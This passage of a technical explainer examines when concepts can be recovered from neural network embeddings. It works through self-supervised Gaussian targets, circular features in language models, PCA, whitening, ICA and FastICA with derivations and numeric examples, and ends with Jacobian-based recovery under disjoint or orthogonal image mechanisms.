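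Training must pull the views together to ensure a linear encoding, because the Gaussian target alone also allows nonlinear ones. For example, an encoding can twist the components into a spiral by rotating each point through an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, and the resulting distribution is still Gaussian.

In simulations with up to 2,048 components, a linear fit from the embedding explained more than 99.9 per cent of the components' variance. VICReg, an older method that only makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, performed equally well. InfoNCE did much worse at most sizes, which Klindt and colleagues attribute to a setting they had not adapted to the dimension. They also tested images of a robot arm with two joints, where a linear fit from the joint angles explained up to 95 per cent of the embedding's variance when they drew the angles from a Gaussian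 distribution, but no more than half when the angles came from recorded movements.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent components and additive noise, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian components. For other distributions, the most stable function of a component still increases monotonically with it, but not linearly. A linear method applied to such an embedding could rank objects correctly by size and still get the differences between their sizes wrong.

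This restriction comes from the training objective. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) studies networks that learn to predict the next embedding in a sequence, without assuming a particular overall distribution for the components. The optimal embedding is a linear function of the components, plus a constant, if the prediction errors are Gaussian in both the world and the model, the encoder loses no information, and the predictions cover the whole space of components. In a simulation of a moving dot, a linear read-out from the embedding explained 94 per cent of the variance in the dot's position.

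A Gaussian embedding is a problem for concept discovery. If e = Dz with D invertible and e is exactly Gaussian, then z = D⁻¹e is Gaussian too. So if the regulariser makes the embedding exactly Gaussian, either the components are Gaussian or the encoding is not linear. If the components are Gaussian, the distribution of the embeddings determines them only up to a rotation, as with the Gaussian width and height earlier. *SplitJEPA* (2026) points out that this rotation can even mix the components that stay fixed between views with those that change.

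According to *UR-JEPA* (2026), a target that fills every dimension pushes the embedding to spread over all its dimensions, even if the data have fewer. Ten components can fill only ten dimensions linearly, so if the embedding has a hundred dimensions and varies equally in all of them, the other ninety must hold nonlinear functions of the components, or noise.

Real embeddings do not match the target Gaussian, however. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) confined batches of 256 64-dimensional embeddings to fewer dimensions and optimised them to pass SIGReg's test. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90 per cent of those confined to 32. In trained networks, too, the variance was concentrated in far fewer dimensions than the embedding had. Images that fall between two classes received shorter embeddings, whereas in a standard Gaussian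 the length is independent of the direction. An unmixing method could use these departures from the Gaussian, but they partly reflect how ambiguous an image is, so the directions the method finds need not be those of the components.

Contrastive networks have a similar problem even without an explicit Gaussian target. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, low-dimensional projections of InfoNCE embeddings become Gaussian as the dimension grows. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) cites the same work for the observation that trained embeddings are approximately Gaussian.

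One approach is to look for the missing information in the images. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts from an embedding e = Qz and chooses the rotation for which each coordinate affects as few pixels as possible. The paper proves that this recovers the components up to order and sign, provided that no two components affect exactly the same set of pixels and that their effects don't cancel. Components such as brightness and contrast, which both change nearly every pixel, could violate the first condition. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) instead changes the target to a distribution in which many values are exactly zero. This distribution has preferred axes, but they will match the components only if the components are distributed similarly.

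### Components on curves and circles

Some components cannot be encoded linearly. Turning an object through 360 degrees gives the same image and hence the same embedding, but an encoding linear in the angle would give different embeddings for 0 and 360 degrees. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that a feature such as pose needs a curved set in the embedding. We can restore linearity by treating the sine and cosine of the angle as two components, but these components depend on each other.

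Language models contain sets of this kind. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles in calculations, for example to work out which day comes a given number of days after another.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same first coordinate, 0.62, and no other single direction puts the days in order either. Principal component analysis returns two axes in the plane of the circle. The variance is the same in every direction of that plane, so the choice of axes is arbitrary, and a different sample of text could rotate them.

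It is less clear whether the circle represents a continuous quantity. The 2024 paper concluded that it respects a continuous notion of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested how sensitive the model is to changes along the circle and where real activations fall on it, and found little evidence that the arcs between the days mean anything. On this reading, the days are seven separate concepts, each with its own direction. A method that assumes one direction per component and no more components than dimensions would still fail, because the seven directions share a plane.

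A component can also lie on an open curve. Let z be an object's size, scaled to vary evenly between −1 and 1, and suppose the network stores it as (z, z²). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so principal component analysis returns two concepts. One is size, and the other is high for both very small and very large objects, which a person inspecting the images might well name as a concept. A linear read-out recovers size perfectly even though e = Dz is false, so an accurate linear read-out doesn't establish that the encoding is linear.

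### Components that are missing or unused

An embedding with too few entries can't hold every component. In an experiment with eight true components, Klindt and colleagues used a network whose embedding had fewer than eight entries. The network kept about as many components as it had entries and recovered the rest poorly. What determines which ones it keeps is still unknown. A linear method can only return directions for the components the embedding retains.

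A network can leave out a component even when it has room to store it. Suppose z₁ hardly changes between views, with a correlation of 0.99, while z₂ has a correlation of 0.9. By the rule from the Gaussian proof, the square of z₁ has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, higher than z₂'s. If training only requires uncorrelated coordinates with variance one, the network will store z₁ and its square, and leave out z₂. A linear method would then return z₁ and its square as if they were separate components. Unequal stability was also one of the differences between the robot arm's recorded movements and the theory. With frames one step apart, a linear read-out explained 71 per cent of the variance of one joint's angle and none of the other's.

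In supervised training, a component may be irrelevant to the labels. If the class vectors v_c all have the same entry for colour, colour cancels out of the class probabilities, and the diversity condition fails. The network may still encode colour, but the theorems no longer determine the form of the encoding.

Suppose three networks classify objects by size z₁ alone, though the objects also vary in colour z₂. Their embeddings are (z₁, z₂), (z₁, z₂³) and (z₁, 0), and their final layers use only the first entry, so all three make the same predictions. Even a perfect unmixing method will return colour correctly only for the first network. For the second it returns the cube of colour, which exaggerates the differences between extreme colours, and for the third it returns only size.

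## Recovery from independence: principal and independent component analysis

If the encoding is linear, the only false solutions left to exclude are the linear blends Az, and assumptions about how the components are distributed can exclude them. Principal component analysis (PCA) assumes only that the components are uncorrelated, but it needs a special mixing matrix. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes full independence and works with any invertible mixing matrix. Leemann and colleagues took a guarantee for each method from the statistical literature and restated it for concept discovery.

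### What principal component analysis requires

PCA looks for perpendicular directions along which the embedding's values are uncorrelated. It finds them by computing the covariance matrix of the embeddings and taking its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Theorem 3.1 of Leemann and colleagues has three conditions:

- The components are uncorrelated.
- Their variances are non-zero and all different.
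- The mixing matrix D is orthogonal, so the network encodes the components along perpendicular directions.

If an orthogonal matrix M then makes the entries of Me uncorrelated, Me equals z up to order and sign.

To see why, let Q = MD, which is also orthogonal, and let V be the diagonal matrix of the component variances. Since Me = Qz, the covariance of the outputs is QVQᵀ. This matrix is diagonal only if the rows of Q are eigenvectors of V. When the variances all differ, the eigenvectors of V lie along the coordinate axes, so each row of Q contains a single 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. When two variances are equal, every direction in the plane of those two components is an eigenvector, so the choice of axes within that plane is arbitrary.

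In practice, the variances must differ by enough to be told apart in a finite sample. Suppose D is the identity matrix and the variances are 1.05 and 1. In a sample of 1,000 images, two uncorrelated components typically have a chance covariance of about 0.03, which turns the principal directions by about 25 degrees. With variances of 4 and 1, they would turn by only about one degree in a sample of the same size.

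The condition on D is harder to satisfy. Take the mixing matrix from the earlier example, D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which encodes the two components along directions 45 degrees apart, and give the components variances 4 and 1. The embedding then has the covariance matrix

[[5, 1], [1, 1]]

Its first eigenvector is (0.97, 0.23), so the first principal component is

0.97e₁ + 0.23e₂ ≈ 0.97z₁ + 1.20z₂

About 28 per cent of the first principal component's variance comes from z₂. The second principal component is roughly −0.23z₁ + 0.74z₂, and 28 per cent of its variance comes from z₁. The two components are uncorrelated, as PCA requires, so collecting more images would not correct the error.

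Some of the training methods discussed earlier do produce an orthogonal encoding. The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues on contrastive learning gives e = cQz, and that of Klindt and colleagues gives e = Qz. But both theorems assume that the components have equal variances, and in that case PCA cannot determine the rotation.

### Whitening and the remaining rotation

We can remove the condition that D is orthogonal by first whitening the embeddings. This means centring them and multiplying by a matrix W that makes their coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. If C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, one choice is W = C^(−1/2), the inverse of the square root of C.

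Take the same D, but now measure both components in units that give them variance one. The covariance matrix is C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and the whitening matrix is

W = (1/√5) × [[2, −1], [−1, 3]]

Applied to e = (z₁ + z₂, z₂), it gives

We ≈ (0.89z₁ + 0.45z₂, −0.45z₁ + 0.89z₂)

These are the true components rotated by about 27 degrees. Whitening has made the two encoding directions perpendicular, but each coordinate still mixes both components.

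The same happens in any number of dimensions. For uncorrelated components with variance one, the whitened data have the mixing matrix WD, and Forré shows in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) that this matrix is always orthogonal. We can't identify which orthogonal matrix it is from the covariance matrix, because white data stay white when we rotate them. PCA can't find it either, since whitening has made all the variances equal. We need some other property of the distribution to find it.

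### Comon's theorem

ICA finds the rotation by requiring the outputs to be independent, which is stronger than requiring them to be uncorrelated. Theorem 3.2 of Leemann and colleagues restates a result that Comon published in 1994. It assumes that the components are independent and have non-zero variances, that at most one of them is Gaussian, and that D has full rank. If a matrix M makes the entries of Me independent of one another, and none of them is constant, then

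Me = PSz

The encoding directions may therefore meet at any angle, and the variances may be equal. The theorem assumes independence between the components of a single image, but different images may depend on one another, as the frames of a video do. Forré notes that as long as sample averages converge to their true values, this dependence affects how quickly they converge but not which answer is correct.

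The proof uses a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953 and 1954. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

Each entry of Me is a weighted sum of the components, so we can apply this theorem to any two outputs:

1. A non-Gaussian component can't appear in two outputs, because the outputs are independent.
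2. Suppose the one Gaussian component appears in two outputs. By step 1, these outputs have no other component in common. Their covariance is then the product of the Gaussian component's two weights and its variance, which is not zero. But independent outputs have zero covariance, so this can't happen either.
3. Each component therefore appears in at most one output. There are K outputs and K components, and no output is constant, so each output contains exactly one component.

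This also shows why a single Gaussian component is harmless. Only another Gaussian component could blend with it and leave the outputs independent.

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem itself has a short proof for two components. For a random variable X, let ψ(t) be the logarithm of the average of exp(itX), where i is the imaginary unit. This function determines the distribution of X. For a sum of independent variables, the functions ψ add up, and ψ is a quadratic polynomial exactly when X is Gaussian. Now suppose that a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ and b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ are independent and that all four weights are non-zero. Multiply the first sum by s and the second by t, and add them. Because z₁ and z₂ are independent, the function ψ of the total is

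ψ₁(a₁s + b₁t) + ψ₂(a₂s + b₂t)

Because the two sums are also independent, the same expression must equal a function of s alone plus a function of t alone. Differentiating once with respect to s and once with respect to t removes both of those functions and leaves

a₁b₁ψ₁″(a₁s + b₁t) + a₂b₂ψ₂″(a₂s + b₂t) = 0

We can vary a₁s + b₁t while holding a₂s + b₂t fixed, so ψ₁″ and ψ₂″ are both constant. Therefore ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic, which makes both components Gaussian.

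With more components, the same kind of argument shows only that each ψ is a polynomial, possibly of higher degree. A 1939 theorem by Marcinkiewicz completes the proof by showing that no probability distribution has a polynomial of degree three or more as its ψ. Forré proves a closely related general result using differences instead of derivatives, so the variables don't need a finite variance.

If several components are Gaussian, ICA still recovers the others. Each non-Gaussian component appears alone in one output, up to scale, while the remaining outputs are arbitrary independent mixtures of only the Gaussian components. With ten components, three of them Gaussian, ICA can recover seven but can't find the right axes for the other three. A user can identify the unreliable outputs by their Gaussian distributions.

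### Using kurtosis to find the rotation

Comon's theorem shows that independent outputs are correct, but it doesn't give a method for finding them. Most algorithms use the fact that a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. The directions in the whitened data that look least Gaussian are therefore good candidates for the components.

One measure of departure from the Gaussian is the excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean zero and variance one, it is

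kurt(X) = E[X⁴] − 3

where E denotes the average. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, it is 3. If we add independent variables of variance one with weights w₁ to w_K whose squares sum to one, the excess kurtosis of the sum is

w₁⁴ kurt(z₁) + … + w_K⁴ kurt(z_K)

With two components, the direction at angle t from z₁ gives the value z₁ cos t + z₂ sin t. If both components are uniform, this value has excess kurtosis −1.2(cos⁴ t + sin⁴ t). The table compares the uniform case with two others.

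| Angle from z₁ | Both uniform | z₁ uniform, z₂ Gaussian | Both Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 60° | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 90° | −1.20 | 0 | 0 |

With two uniform components, the excess kurtosis is furthest from zero along the true components and closest to zero halfway between them. With one Gaussian component, it is furthest from zero only along z₁, but this is enough to find both components because z₂ must be perpendicular to z₁ in white data. With two Gaussian components, the excess kurtosis is the same in every direction.

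Forré proves the general version, that no direction has a larger absolute excess kurtosis than the component with the largest value, and that only directions along such a component reach it. We can therefore find one such component, then repeat the search among the directions perpendicular to those already found.

This method requires components with nonzero excess kurtosis, a stronger requirement than being non-Gaussian. Forré gives the example of a variable that equals 0 with probability two thirds and takes the values a and −a with probability one sixth each. Its excess kurtosis is zero. Two such components satisfy the conditions of Comon's theorem, but a search based on kurtosis can't separate them.

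### FastICA step by step

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja introduced in 1997, is the most common algorithm for this search. The version based on kurtosis works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from the embeddings and whiten them, which gives a vector x = We for each image.
2. Choose a random direction w of length one. The inner product w · x is a first guess at the value of some component.
3. Replace w with E[x(w · x)³] − 3w, where the average runs over all images.
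4. Subtract any part of w that lies along directions already found, and rescale w to length one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until w stops changing, apart from its sign. Then return to step 2 for the next component.
6. Stack the K directions as the rows of a matrix R, and return M = RW.

Suppose the current value w · x contains the component z_j with weight c_j. The average in step 3 changes this weight to kurt(z_j) × c_j³. Cubing shrinks small weights much more than large ones, so one component soon dominates.

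In the whitening example, the first coordinate was 0.89z₁ + 0.45z₂. If we start from this coordinate, the weight of z₂ is half that of z₁. With two uniform components, each step cubes this ratio, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.125, then to 0.002, and then to less than one part in 100 million. The search ends at the direction (0.89, −0.45) in the whitened data, and the perpendicular direction is (0.45, 0.89). Multiplying by W gives

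M = RW = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

This is the inverse of D, so Me returns both components.

Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it raises values to the fourth power. In a sample of 10,000 images, one value ten standard deviations from the mean adds about 1 to the estimate. Many implementations therefore replace the cube with a function that grows more slowly, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and adjust the subtracted term to match. The modified algorithm can also separate components whose excess kurtosis is zero.

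Another approach, maximum likelihood, is to choose a probability density for each component and adjust M to make the observed embeddings as probable as possible. The true densities are unknown, but Forré shows that the method can still work when the chosen ones are somewhat wrong. He derives the conditions under which the correct M remains a stable solution, meaning that the algorithm returns to it after a small disturbance. If the chosen densities are correct, these conditions hold exactly when at most one component is Gaussian.

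None of these algorithms checks whether its outputs are independent. FastICA returns the least Gaussian uncorrelated outputs it can find, even if no matrix M could make the outputs independent.

### Nearly Gaussian components and finite samples

With unlimited data, any departure from the Gaussian is enough for recovery, but in a finite sample the departure has to be larger than the chance variation. For n values drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the estimated excess kurtosis varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(24/n), which is 0.05 for 10,000 images. If the true components have an excess kurtosis of only 0.05, it is no larger than the chance variation. Reducing that variation to a tenth of the true excess kurtosis would take about a million images.

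Having many components makes the search harder, even if each is far from Gaussian. With 100 uniform components, a random starting direction blends nearly all of them and typically has an excess kurtosis of about −0.035. In a sample of 10,000 images, chance variation can hide a value this small, so the first steps of FastICA may not move toward any component.

High-dimensional samples also contain directions that look non-Gaussian only by chance. Suppose we draw 100,000 embeddings from a standard Gaussian distribution in 768 dimensions and choose the direction that points at one of them. That embedding has a value of about √768 ≈ 28 along this direction, while nearly all the others stay within a few units of zero. This single value raises the estimated excess kurtosis to almost 6, compared with 3 for a Laplace distribution. A search for large kurtosis would return such directions even though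 the true distribution has no preferred axes. Repeating the analysis on fresh images would expose them, because the search would return different directions.

### Gaussian noise in the embedding

Real embeddings also vary in ways that the components don't explain. Suppose e = Dz + n, where n is Gaussian noise independent of the components. Forré proves that if the components are independent and none is Gaussian, the distribution of the embeddings still determines D up to the order and scale of its columns. This holds even if the noise is correlated across coordinates and we don't know its covariance.

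The distributions of the components are harder to determine. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a component that equals 1 or −1 and Gaussian noise with variance one. The embedding would have the same distribution if there were no noise and the component itself had that Gaussian spread around 1 and −1, so we can't tell from the data whether the spread belongs to the component or the noise.

Forré resolves this by requiring every component to be Gaussian-free, meaning that we can't write it as the sum of two independent variables, one of them Gaussian. Every variable that is bounded on at least one side is Gaussian-free, and so is every variable with a Laplace distribution. The on-or-off component with Gaussian spread is non-Gaussian but not Gaussian-free. If all components are Gaussian-free and the columns of D are linearly independent, the data determine D, the distribution of each component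 and the covariance of the noise, apart from the order, scale and zero point of the components.

The condition doesn't restrict which embeddings the model can describe. Forré proves that every variable splits into a Gaussian-free part and an independent Gaussian part in essentially one way, so we can always move the Gaussian parts into the noise. But this changes what counts as the component. If an object's true size varies around two typical values, the Gaussian-free component indicates only which of the two applies.

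Even complete knowledge of D doesn't give the exact components of a particular image. Applying its inverse to a noisy embedding gives

D⁻¹e = z + D⁻¹n

so each concept value contains some noise. The equation Me = PSz then no longer holds exactly for any M.

Noise also disrupts whitening. The covariance matrix of the embeddings now includes the noise's covariance, so whitening no longer makes the encoding directions perpendicular. In the two-component example with unit variances, adding independent noise of variance 0.5 to each coordinate leaves the two directions about 73 degrees apart after whitening. FastICA considers only perpendicular directions, so it can't match both, however large the sample. If we know the covariance of the noise, we can subtract it before whitening. Otherwise we can estimate D from cumulants of order three or higher. Cumulants add up over independent variables, and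 those of order three or higher are zero for Gaussian variables, so Gaussian noise doesn't affect them.

### Why correlated components are out of reach

PCA and FastICA both require uncorrelated outputs, so they can't recover true components that are correlated. If M is correct, then Me = PSz. Reordering and rescaling don't remove correlations, so the outputs would also be correlated and M would not meet the requirement. Leemann and colleagues consider this a serious limitation because concepts often occur together, as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns do in their traffic-light example.

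We can calculate how close uncorrelated outputs can come to correlated components. Suppose z₁ and z₂ have variance one and correlation ρ, and we pair each output with one component. The average correlation within the pairs is at most

(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ))/2

For ρ = 0.5 this is 0.97, and when both outputs reach that value, each also has a correlation of 0.26 with the other component. For ρ = 0.9 the two correlations are 0.85 and 0.53. The values 0.97 and 0.85 are upper limits. FastICA chooses the rotation that makes the outputs least Gaussian, and those outputs may be much further from the components.

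Alternatively, one output can match its component exactly and the other can contain all the error. In the earlier height and weight example, the outputs could be height and the part of weight that height doesn't predict. Someone inspecting the images might well accept the second output as a concept, although it isn't weight.

Uncorrelated components can still depend on each other. Suppose lighting makes two components vary strongly in some images and hardly at all in others, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative regardless of the other. Their correlation is zero, but a large value of one makes a large value of the other more likely. So Comon's theorem doesn't apply, although FastICA would still return an answer. A simple check is to correlate the squares of the outputs. If the outputs were independent, these correlations would be zero apart from sampling error.

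Independence may also hold within groups of images but not across the whole collection. Photographs of animals and of vehicles, for instance, might each have independent components, but with different mixing matrices. Semnani, Usevich and Robeva (2026) study this case in *Identifiability from Moments in Independent Component Analysis Mixture Models*, using moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. A moment's order is the number of factors in each product. They prove that moments up to order five or higher determine the size of each group, its mixing matrix and the corresponding moments of its components, except for the ordering and scale of the components. The embedding must have more dimensions than the highest order used, and the number of groups must stay below a limit that grows with the dimension.

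The result holds for generic parameters, meaning all except a negligible set. Semnani and colleagues show that it can fail for special families, such as one in which at least two of the mixing matrices are triangular. Estimating the moments would also take an enormous amount of data, because an embedding with 100 dimensions has about 97 million different moments up to order five.

### Independent components of word and sentence embeddings

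ICA has produced consistent results on language embeddings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied FastICA to word embeddings from seven languages, including English, Arabic and Japanese. Each language's embeddings were trained on separate text and covered 50,000 words in 300 dimensions. They ran ICA on each language separately and used translations only afterwards, to pair up the axes.

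Many axes had a recognisable meaning that recurred across the languages, such as first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants or meals. In a separate set of English embeddings, "ferrari" had high values on one axis for cars and another for Italian words. When Yamagiwa and colleagues correlated the English axes with the Spanish ones, each of the 100 axes they displayed clearly matched its partner and correlated little with the rest. PCA axes paired the same way matched less well. Both methods whiten the embeddings, so ICA's improvement came entirely from the final rotation.

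Yamagiwa and colleagues also found matching axes in BERT, a language model that gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, and in five image models. For the image models, they used 100,000 ImageNet photographs and matched the image axes to word axes through the class names.

The ICA axes were also far less Gaussian than the PCA axes. This alone is weak evidence, because FastICA maximizes non-Gaussianity and can find non-Gaussian directions by chance in high dimensions. The agreement between languages is more convincing, since chance directions in separately trained embeddings would not line up across translations.

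Agreement across languages shows that the distributions of their word embeddings have similar non-Gaussian shapes, but not that the axes are the true components. If two topics are correlated in the same way in every language, ICA will blend them in the same way each time. Whether the axes correspond to separate components depends on whether the components are independent.

Topics are unlikely to be exactly independent, but the violation can be small. If two topics each cover 2 per cent of the vocabulary and share no words, they are dependent, because a word in one cannot be in the other, but their correlation is only −0.02. Each topic also has an excess kurtosis of about 45, which makes it easy for ICA to find. If half the words in each topic also belong to the other, however, the correlation rises to 0.49, and no method with uncorrelated outputs can return both. ICA is therefore more trustworthy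 for rare topics with little overlap than for related ones, such as Italian words and food.

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, tested 25 models that embed whole texts. In one test, they applied FastICA to a set of English sentences and their translations. Every meaning occurs once in each language, so the language of a sentence is nearly independent of its content. Language also takes two equally common values, which gives it an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible. If a model encodes language linearly, ICA should be able to isolate it.

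Myntti and colleagues measured how much the embeddings of each translation pair differed along each ICA axis. For English and French, the differences were concentrated in a clear peak in one high-scoring model, but not in a model that scored lower on the same task.

They then tested whether this concentration predicted how the models ranked on benchmarks with other kinds of text pairs. The rank correlation was 0.81 for school science questions and their answers and 0.76 for German questions and answers from websites, but only 0.29 for Bulgarian ones and 0.18 for documents and their summaries. Another measure, which doesn't assume linearity, counts how many nearest neighbours the two texts of a pair share. Its rank correlation with the Bulgarian benchmark was 0.93. This suggests that the models may encode the relation between question and answer in a form that a few linear directions don't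 capture, although it's also possible that FastICA failed to find the right directions.

The main results used 32 ICA axes, although the embeddings had many more dimensions. With many axes, FastICA either failed to converge or produced no peaks, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to their small and homogeneous data sets. The standard software they used keeps the 32 principal components with the largest variance. If the embedding encodes more than 32 true components, each of the 32 coordinates it keeps may blend many of them. No square matrix M can then separate them all, and Comon's theorem no longer applies.

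## Recovery of dependent components from the way images are generated

ICA can't return correlated components because it requires its outputs to be independent. Leemann and colleagues instead make an assumption about how each component changes the image, and none about which component values occur together. For example, the colours of a bird's wings and head are correlated across species, but changing the wings' colour alters only the pixels on the wings. If the encoder's sensitivity to individual pixels reflects this separation, we can use that sensitivity to find the concept directions.

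### Disjoint and independent mechanisms

For an image with L pixel values and K components, the Jacobian of the generating process, J_g, is an L × K matrix with one column per component. Each column describes its component's effect on the image by listing how much each pixel value changes when that component rises slightly and the others stay fixed.

The process has disjoint mechanisms if, in every image, each pixel value changes with at most one component. No two columns of J_g then have non-zero entries in the same row. For example, three rectangles side by side meet this condition if each component sets the brightness of a different rectangle.

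Independent mechanisms are a weaker requirement. The columns of J_g only have to be perpendicular to one another, so two components may change the same pixels as long as the products of their effects sum to zero. In an image of a white horizontal bar on a black background, moving the bar up brightens the pixels along its top edge and darkens those along its bottom edge, while thickening it brightens both. With one pixel per edge, the effects are (1, −1) and (1, 1), and their inner product is zero. The bar's position and thickness may still be strongly correlated, because "independent" does not mean statistically independent here.

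Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues introduced the orthogonality condition in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021). They took the idea from research on causality, which often assumes that the separate parts of a causal process don't influence each other. Their example is a room with several speakers and microphones, where nobody has tuned one speaker's position to another's. They also point out that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With 10,000 pixel values, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01.

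The effects of real components aren't random directions, however. If two components each brighten a random half of the pixels by the same amount, the cosine between their effects is 0.5 regardless of the number of pixels. Orthogonality also depends on the units of the pixel values. If we double the value of the top pixel in the bar example, the effects become (2, −1) and (2, 1), which are no longer perpendicular. Disjoint effects stay disjoint under any such rescaling.

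### How the components appear in the encoder's gradients

A discovery method can't compute J_g, because it has no access to the generating process. It can compute J_f, the K × L Jacobian of the encoder, whose rows give the sensitivity of each embedding coordinate to every pixel value. To connect the two matrices, Leemann and colleagues require a faithful encoder, which has two properties:

- The encoding is linear, e = Dz, and D has full rank.
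- The encoder doesn't respond to pixel changes that are perpendicular to the effects of all the components. In symbols, J_f r = 0 for every such change r.

The first property gives J_f J_g = D by the chain rule. Now take any small change v in the pixel values and split it into a part that the components can produce and a perpendicular remainder:

v = J_g a + r

The encoder doesn't respond to r, so J_f v = J_f J_g a = Da. The vector a contains the changes in the components that come closest to producing v. We can calculate it as a = J_g⁺v, where J_g⁺ = (J_gᵀJ_g)⁻¹J_gᵀ is the pseudoinverse of J_g. Since this works for every v,

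J_f = D J_g⁺

If the effects are perpendicular, J_gᵀJ_g is diagonal, and each row of J_g⁺ is one component's effect divided by its squared length. Applying the correct unmixing matrix D⁻¹ to J_f therefore gives a matrix whose rows are the components' effects, up to scale.

Suppose an image has four pixels. The first component changes the first two pixels and the second component changes the other two, twice as strongly, so J_g has the columns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2). Its pseudoinverse has the rows (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/4, 1/4). With the mixing matrix D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] from the earlier examples,

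J_f = [[1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4], [0, 0, 1/4, 1/4]]

The first embedding coordinate is sensitive to all four pixels because it contains both components. Multiplying by M = [[1, −1], [0, 1]] subtracts the second row from the first:

MJ_f = [[1/2, 1/2, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1/4, 1/4]]

The rows no longer share any pixels, and M is the inverse of D.

### Disjoint effects in a single image

Suppose the generating process has disjoint mechanisms and the encoder is faithful. By Theorem 3.3 of Leemann and colleagues, if M is invertible and the rows of MJ_f share no pixels in one image, then Me = PSz for all images.

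To prove this, let E = MD, so that Me = Ez and MJ_f = E J_g⁺. Each row of E J_g⁺ is a sum of the components' effects, weighted by the corresponding row of E. The effects occupy different pixels, so they can't cancel. If a component had a non-zero weight in two rows, both rows would be non-zero on that component's pixels, which contradicts the assumption that no two rows are non-zero on the same pixel. Each component therefore appears in only one row. E has K rows for K components, and none of its rows can be all zeros because E is invertible, so each row contains exactly one component. E therefore only reorders and rescales the components.

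The proof also gives a way to calculate M without optimisation. When a pixel responds to only one component, its column in J_f is a multiple of that component's encoding direction. In the example, the first pixel's column is (1/2, 0) and the third's is (1/4, 1/4), which point along the two columns of D. Choosing K such pixels with linearly independent columns and inverting the matrix they form is enough. For the first and third pixels, the inverse is [[2, −2], [0, 4]], which is M with its rows rescaled.

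This argument does not use probability, so the components may be correlated or Gaussian. The theorem therefore also determines the rotation that the distribution of a Gaussian embedding leaves undetermined. The components must still be able to vary separately. If weight were an exact function of height, the images would show the effect of changing both together but never the effect of changing either one alone.

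### Orthogonal effects and the need for a second image

If the effects are only perpendicular, one image is not enough. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are 1/|effect|² for each component. The rows of MJ_f are perpendicular exactly when EΓEᵀ is diagonal, which is true of every matrix

E = ΛQΓ^(−1/2)

where Λ is diagonal and Q is any orthogonal matrix. As with whitening, a rotation remains free.

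In the four-pixel example, one such matrix is E = [[1, 2], [1, −2]], which returns the blends z₁ + 2z₂ and z₁ − 2z₂. Their gradients, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2), are perpendicular, although each involves every pixel. The table shows what happens to these blends in other images.

| Image | Effect of z₁ | Effect of z₂ | Inner product of the blend's two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0 |
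| Both effects twice as strong | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 4) | 0 |
| Only the effect of z₂ weaker | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.5 |

The blend passes in the second image because both effects grew by the same factor. It fails in the third, where the ratio of the two effect sizes is different.

Theorem 3.4 guarantees that Me = PSz if the mechanisms are independent, the encoder is faithful, and an invertible M makes the rows of MJ_f perpendicular in two images, a and b. The sizes of the components' effects must also change by different factors between a and b, a condition Leemann and colleagues call non-equal magnitude ratios.

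In the proof, the first image restricts E to the form ΛQΓ_a^(−1/2). (The published proof swaps two exponents at this step, but its conclusion is correct.) Inserting this form into the condition for the second image shows that

QΓ_bΓ_a⁻¹Qᵀ

must be diagonal. The middle matrix Γ_bΓ_a⁻¹ is diagonal too, and its entries are the squared factors by which the effect sizes differ between the images. If these are all different, Q can only reorder the components and change their signs, for the same reason as in the PCA proof.

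Here, too, there is a direct calculation. Compute J_fJ_fᵀ in each image, and multiply the first result by the inverse of the second. The eigenvectors of the product are the encoding directions. For the first and last images in the table, the product is

[[1, −0.75], [0, 0.25]]

Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the columns of D. Its eigenvalues, 1 and 0.25, are the squared ratios of the effect sizes. A user can therefore check from the encoder's gradients alone whether the ratios differ, provided the other assumptions hold. With more than two images, no single pair of images has to separate all the components, as long as any two components have different ratios for at least one pair.

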